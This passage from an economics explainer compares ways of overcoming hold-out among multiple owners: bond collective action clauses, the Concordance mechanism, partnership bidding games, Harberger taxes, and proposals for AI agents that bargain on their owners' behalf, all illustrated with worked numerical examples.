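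Newer clauses combine the votes of several series. Under the strongest version, one 75% majority across all of them is enough. If the country's bonds had a total face value of $20 billion and traded at the same discount, a blocking stake would cost about $1.5 billion. Ecuador and Argentina were the first to use combined voting, in 2020, though their version also required a vote within each series.

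The IMF's *A Stocktaking of the International Architecture for Resolving Private Sector Sovereign Debt* (2025) reports very high participation in bond restructurings with the newer clauses, and only one case of hold-out. This good record covers only five restructurings, according to Pakistan Today's *IMF highlights advances, complexities in sovereign debt restructuring*, which identifies the one disputed series as a Sri Lankan bond due in 2022.

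Loans are harder to restructure because few loan contracts allow a majority to bind the rest. Ghana, Sri Lanka, Zambia and Suriname were still negotiating with loan creditors when the IMF reported. The Bretton Woods Project's *Legislative pathways to sovereign debt relief* (2025) criticises the IMF's reliance on contract terms, which can't combine votes across different kinds of debt. Bonds suit voting unusually well because each bond in a series promises the same payments. A dataset and a network link have no common measure, so a majority of their owners could easily accept terms that ruin one of them.

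### Making owners pay for changing the outcome

Kominers and Weyl's own family of mechanisms, which they call Concordance, keeps the fixed shares but replaces the vote with a comparison of gains and losses. The version they recommend for now works as follows:

1. An outside authority fixes each owner's share, using public estimates such as property valuations.
2. The buyer makes one offer for everything.
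3. Each owner reports the lowest sum it would accept for its own input.
4. The sale goes ahead if the offer at least equals the total of these reports. Each owner receives its fixed share.
5. An owner whose report changed the decision pays a tax equal to the net harm this did to the other owners.

If the offer is o, owner i's share is sᵢ, and the other owners' reports add up to Rᵢ, the others would receive (1 − sᵢ)o from a sale and give up Rᵢ. Owner i changes the decision if the sale happens although the others would together lose by it, or fails although they would gain. The tax is then

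|(1 − sᵢ)o − Rᵢ|.

Suppose the buyer offers the five owners $80k, their shares are equal, and they report honestly. The reports total $70k, so the sale goes ahead and each owner receives $16k. The owner with the $30k input loses $14k. It could stop the sale by reporting $45k, but it would then pay a tax of $24k, the net gain the other four would lose. It therefore does better to report honestly and accept the loss.

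The owner with the $5k input pays a $1k tax because, without its low report, the others would have refused to give up inputs worth $65k for $64k. It still gains $10k overall. No owner's report affects its share of the offer, so reporting honestly is its best policy whatever the others do.

The mechanism protects the group from selling for less than its inputs are worth in total, but an individual member can still receive less than their own input is worth. How much a member can lose depends on how accurate the estimates are. If the shares were exactly proportional to the fallback payoffs, the owner of the $30k input would receive $34.3k of the $80k, and everyone would gain. Kominers and Weyl regard this as an approximate property right, and in their shorter article they call the approach "partially coercive".

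In return, hold-out no longer gets worse as the group grows. A sale is at least as likely to succeed as if one person owned everything. If the owners' values are independent and no share is too large, a buyer can predict the total of those values more accurately as the number of owners grows. The buyer can then offer slightly more than that total, and nearly every worthwhile sale goes ahead.

However, the tax is hard to predict, and owners may not have the cash to pay it. At least part of the money also has to leave the group, or owners could profit by manipulating the tax. Kominers and Weyl propose a partial refund, but it is always zero when all shares are equal.

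The mechanism is also vulnerable to collusion and to owners who register as two agents. Suppose the owner of the $30k input registers two agents with a 10% share each, and both report a minimum of $50k. The sale fails, but neither agent pays any tax, because the other's report alone would have stopped it.

Other versions make different compromises. In one, each owner pays for the harm its report would cause on average. The payments can then all go back to the owners, which balances the budget, but the designer has to know the probability of every possible value. In another, owners bid money for or against the sale, and the side with the larger total wins. This also balances the budget, but owners no longer have a simple reason to be honest, and Kominers and Weyl hadn't worked out how owners would behave.

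### Sharing ownership from the start

Private information is less of an obstacle to trade when the parties already share ownership of what they are trading. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who each own part of an asset and must decide which of them should keep it. Each partner privately knows how much it values the whole asset. If the shares are equal, a mechanism can always give the asset to the partner who values it most, without outside money, and leave every partner expecting to gain. No mechanism can do this if one partner owns everything, as the seller does in the sale that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied.

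A seller always wants a high price and a buyer always wants a low one, but a partner may end up either buying or selling. A partner that overstates its value might have to buy at too high a price, and one that understates it might have to sell at too low a price. These risks discourage lying, so the mechanism doesn't have to pay partners as much to report their values honestly.

Cramton and colleagues also designed a bidding game for this purpose. With equal shares, it has three steps:

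1. Each partner submits a sealed bid.
2. The highest bidder gets the asset.
3. Every partner pays its own bid minus the average of the other bids. A partner for whom this figure is negative receives money.

Suppose two partners each own half of an asset, and the value each places on the whole asset is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100k. In equilibrium, a partner who values the asset at v thousand dollars bids v²/200 thousand dollars. If the values are $80k and $40k, the bids are $32k and $8k, so the first partner gets the asset and pays the second the difference of $24k. Both do better than if they had kept their half shares, which are worth $40k to the first and $20k to the second.

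The partners have to join before they see the bids. If the values were $60k and $40k, the partner with the lower value would receive only $10k for a half share worth $20k to it, and would regret joining. But before the bids are known, even a partner with a value of $50k, which has the least to gain, expects to gain about $4.2k.

Shares don't have to be exactly equal. With n partners, shares rᵢ and values spread evenly as above, an efficient mechanism exists if

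r₁^(n/(n−1)) + … + rₙ^(n/(n−1)) ≤ n/(n + 1).

This allows one partner to hold as much as 79% when there are two partners and 82% when there are twenty. When shares are unequal, the game also needs payments before the bidding to compensate large shareholders, and calculating these payments requires knowing how values are distributed.

Many partnerships let one partner name a price and the other choose whether to buy or sell at that price. This can give the asset to the partner who values it less, because the first partner usually names a price different from what the asset is worth to them.

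The owners of separate inputs could use Cramton and colleagues' approach only if they pooled the inputs first, ideally before learning what each could earn elsewhere. Pooling would require everyone's consent, but any later dispute would be over one jointly owned asset. As discussed under hold-up, pooling also gives a firm less reason to improve its own link, because the firm no longer controls it.

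### Taxing the price an owner names

Another way to discourage exaggeration is to charge owners for it. Under a tax usually named after the economist Arnold Harberger, an owner publicly declares a price for its property, regularly pays a percentage of that price, and must sell to anyone who offers the declared price. Declaring a high price increases the tax, while declaring a low one may force the owner to sell too cheaply.

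In the earlier example of a private cost, the network firm had a cost of $10k and did best to claim $30k. If it also pays a tax at rate t on a claim of x thousand dollars, its expected gain is

(x − 10)(50 − x)/40 − tx,

which is largest at x = 30 − 20t. A 20% tax lowers the claim to $26k and raises the chance of running the job from 50% to 60%. To make the firm claim its true cost, the tax would have to be 100%, so the firm would pay $10k in tax on an input worth $10k.

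In general, an owner will state an honest price when the tax rate equals the chance that somebody would buy at that price. A low tax may be enough for a house that few people want, but it does little to stop an owner from overpricing an input that an assembler is almost certain to need. Owners who truly place a high value on their property must also pay the tax.

The duty to sell to a buyer who meets the declared price is essential, because an owner could otherwise declare a low price to the tax collector and demand a high one from the buyer. Kominers and Weyl add that any self-assessment scheme that makes honesty an owner's best policy must give the same payoffs as a mechanism of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves type. Such a scheme therefore still needs awkward taxes or subsidies.

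### AI agents that bargain for their owners

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, combines several of these ideas in a proposal for AI agents, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an agent that knows their preferences and constantly bargains for them. A delivery truck's agent might pay the residents of a street for the fumes, or choose another route if that were cheaper. If a developer wanted to put up an ugly building, its agent would have to find a price that every homeowner would accept.

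Krier recognises that a homeowner could then hold out for an absurd price. His first answer is a voluntary bargaining club. The owners' agents privately enter the least they would accept, and software turns these minimums into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, each owner receives the same clearing price. Krier argues that owners can't gain by exaggerating their minimums, because doing so may prevent the deal and doesn't increase their payment.

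Paying every owner the same price doesn't work for the five owners with minimums of $5k, $10k, $10k, $15k and $30k. The minimums total $70k, well below the buyer's $100k, but the lowest common price that all five would accept is $30k. The buyer would have to pay $150k, so it refuses, and a worthwhile job fails.

An owner can also gain by exaggerating, because the highest claim sets the price for everyone. Suppose the fifth owner's minimum were $15k instead of $30k. With honest claims, each owner would get $15k and the buyer would pay $75k. If any one owner claimed $20k, all five would get $20k, and the buyer would still be willing to pay the $100k total. A common price works better in an ordinary market, where the buyer can leave out the most expensive sellers, than it does here, where the buyer needs all five.

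The software could instead pay each owner its minimum, and the job would go ahead for $70k, but every owner would then have a reason to overstate its minimum. Dividing the buyer's payment equally would remove that incentive but leave the fifth owner with at most $20k for an input worth $30k.

Krier also proposes that people who repeatedly name extreme prices lose voting weight or pay a tax on their claims, though the essay mentions no duty to sell at the claimed price. A coalition that vetoes a project would also have to reimburse other people for the losses the veto causes them.

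| Krier's proposal | What happens to an owner's veto | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| One offer at a common price | The owner keeps it | The highest claim sets the price |
| Tax on high claims | The owner keeps it but pays for it | Owners with real losses pay too |
| Less voting weight for extreme bidders | Others can override the owner | It may silence an honest objector |
| Reimbursement by those who veto | The owner can refuse only by paying | People can exaggerate what they lost |

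The last rule resembles the Concordance tax. If the buyer offers $20k to each owner, the fifth loses $10k by accepting. If it refuses, it must reimburse the other four for the $40k they would have gained in total. It therefore accepts, and the worthwhile job goes ahead. But Krier's rule pays the money to the people who claim to be harmed. The owner with the $15k input could claim that the input was worth only $5k and collect an extra $10k. The Concordance tax doesn't go to those who report the harm, so owners have no such incentive to lie.

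Krier also accepts that agents will need computing power and privacy protection, but he expects a negotiation that now costs $10,000 in legal fees to cost pennies. He suggests that public vouchers could pay for agents for people who can't afford them. In his view, courts would still have to enforce contracts, and the state would have to forbid dangerous acts that nobody should be able to buy permission for, such as releasing a pathogen.

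Krier concedes that somebody must decide who holds which rights before bargaining begins. That decision affects who ends up richer and sometimes which deal they make. A poor farmer, for example, may sell a right cheaply because he needs cash. Krier would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. He warns that people would stop investing if property rights were always open to renegotiation, so some rules should stay fixed.

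The essay is less clear about who has a veto. Krier says a community should decide on its neighbourhood's character by equal votes, but in his example of the ugly building every homeowner has to agree to a price. He admits better coordination could allow minorities to hold majorities hostage and says this will require clever mechanisms. The essay is a proposal and doesn't test any of these rules.

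### What cheaper bargaining can and can't change

Krier's main hope is that AI will make bargaining far cheaper. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that AI agents could eventually handle the tasks that make markets costly to use, namely learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, at very low cost. In the computing job, agents could look for a substitute for standard processors, draft a contract that pays only if everyone signs, and check that each input arrives.

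But an owner can have good reason to hold out even if bargaining is free. The last owner to sign could still demand a large share, and owners with private costs could exaggerate them.

If waiting is less of a burden, agents may even do more of it. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people often settle because their time is scarce, whereas AI agents can start negotiating earlier, run many negotiations at once and continue for longer. In the example of the two owners who each wanted the other to sign first, the discount factor was 0.9, and about four rounds passed on average before either came to bargain. If faster agents made each round about a tenth as long, the discount factor would rise to 0.99. Each owner would come with a 1% chance per round, and about 49 rounds would pass. The delay in days would be about the same, and each owner could still expect only about $25k.

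Low costs can also encourage abuse. AI tools that write job applications can flood employers and make it harder to pick the right candidate. Objections to a project could similarly multiply if an agent could write one for pennies. One person may also find it easier to pose as many, which would help an owner who wants extra votes or a way around the Concordance tax. Shahidi and colleagues suggest charging fees for some online actions and using digital identity systems to verify that each account belongs to a different person.

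Anonymity can help a buyer too. Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that sellers wouldn't raise their prices. AI agents might make anonymous buying easier, but Kominers and Weyl doubt that secret purchases are a general solution. If they became common, sellers would suspect that their plots were part of larger projects and ask for more, even from ordinary buyers.

The most promising use of AI may be making complicated rules practical. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to help people work out and express detailed preferences, which some market designs need but most people find too tiring to provide. An agent could also explain a Concordance tax to an owner or calculate the owner's best bid in Cramton and colleagues' game. But because the agent would still serve its owner, it would report a cost honestly only if the rules made that worthwhile or the owner told it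 to. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether AI agents will improve welfare overall.

### Choosing a rule

The right rule depends on why the parties fail to agree. Some of the remedies below come from earlier sections.

| Cause of failure | Rule that addresses it | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer misses a plan that everyone would accept | Show how many parties gain under each plan | Somebody must know the payoffs |
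| The buyer fears paying for an incomplete set | Make payments due only if all sign | Owners can still wait |
| Each owner wants to sign last | Cancel every offer after one refusal | The buyer must be unable to come back with a new offer |
| Parties commit to incompatible demands | Let a deal pass with one vote fewer | The group must be able to act without the dissenter or bind it |
| An investor fears that others will take its gains | Give it a non-renegotiable option | Other parties with vetoes must fix their prices too |
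| A few creditors refuse terms that most accept | Let a supermajority bind all of them | Dissenters lose their veto, and other debts may fall outside the clause |
| Many owners have private costs | Use Concordance | Some owners may sell at a loss, and taxes may leave the group |
| Partners disagree about who should keep a joint asset | Start with fairly equal shares and use the bidding game | Partners must join before they see the bids |
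| Owners exaggerate their prices | Tax declared prices and require owners to sell at them | Honest owners pay too |
| One owner poses as several | Verify identities and fix shares in advance | An owner may still divide its asset among real partners |
| Search, drafting or monitoring costs too much | Let AI agents do the work | The reasons to hold out remain |
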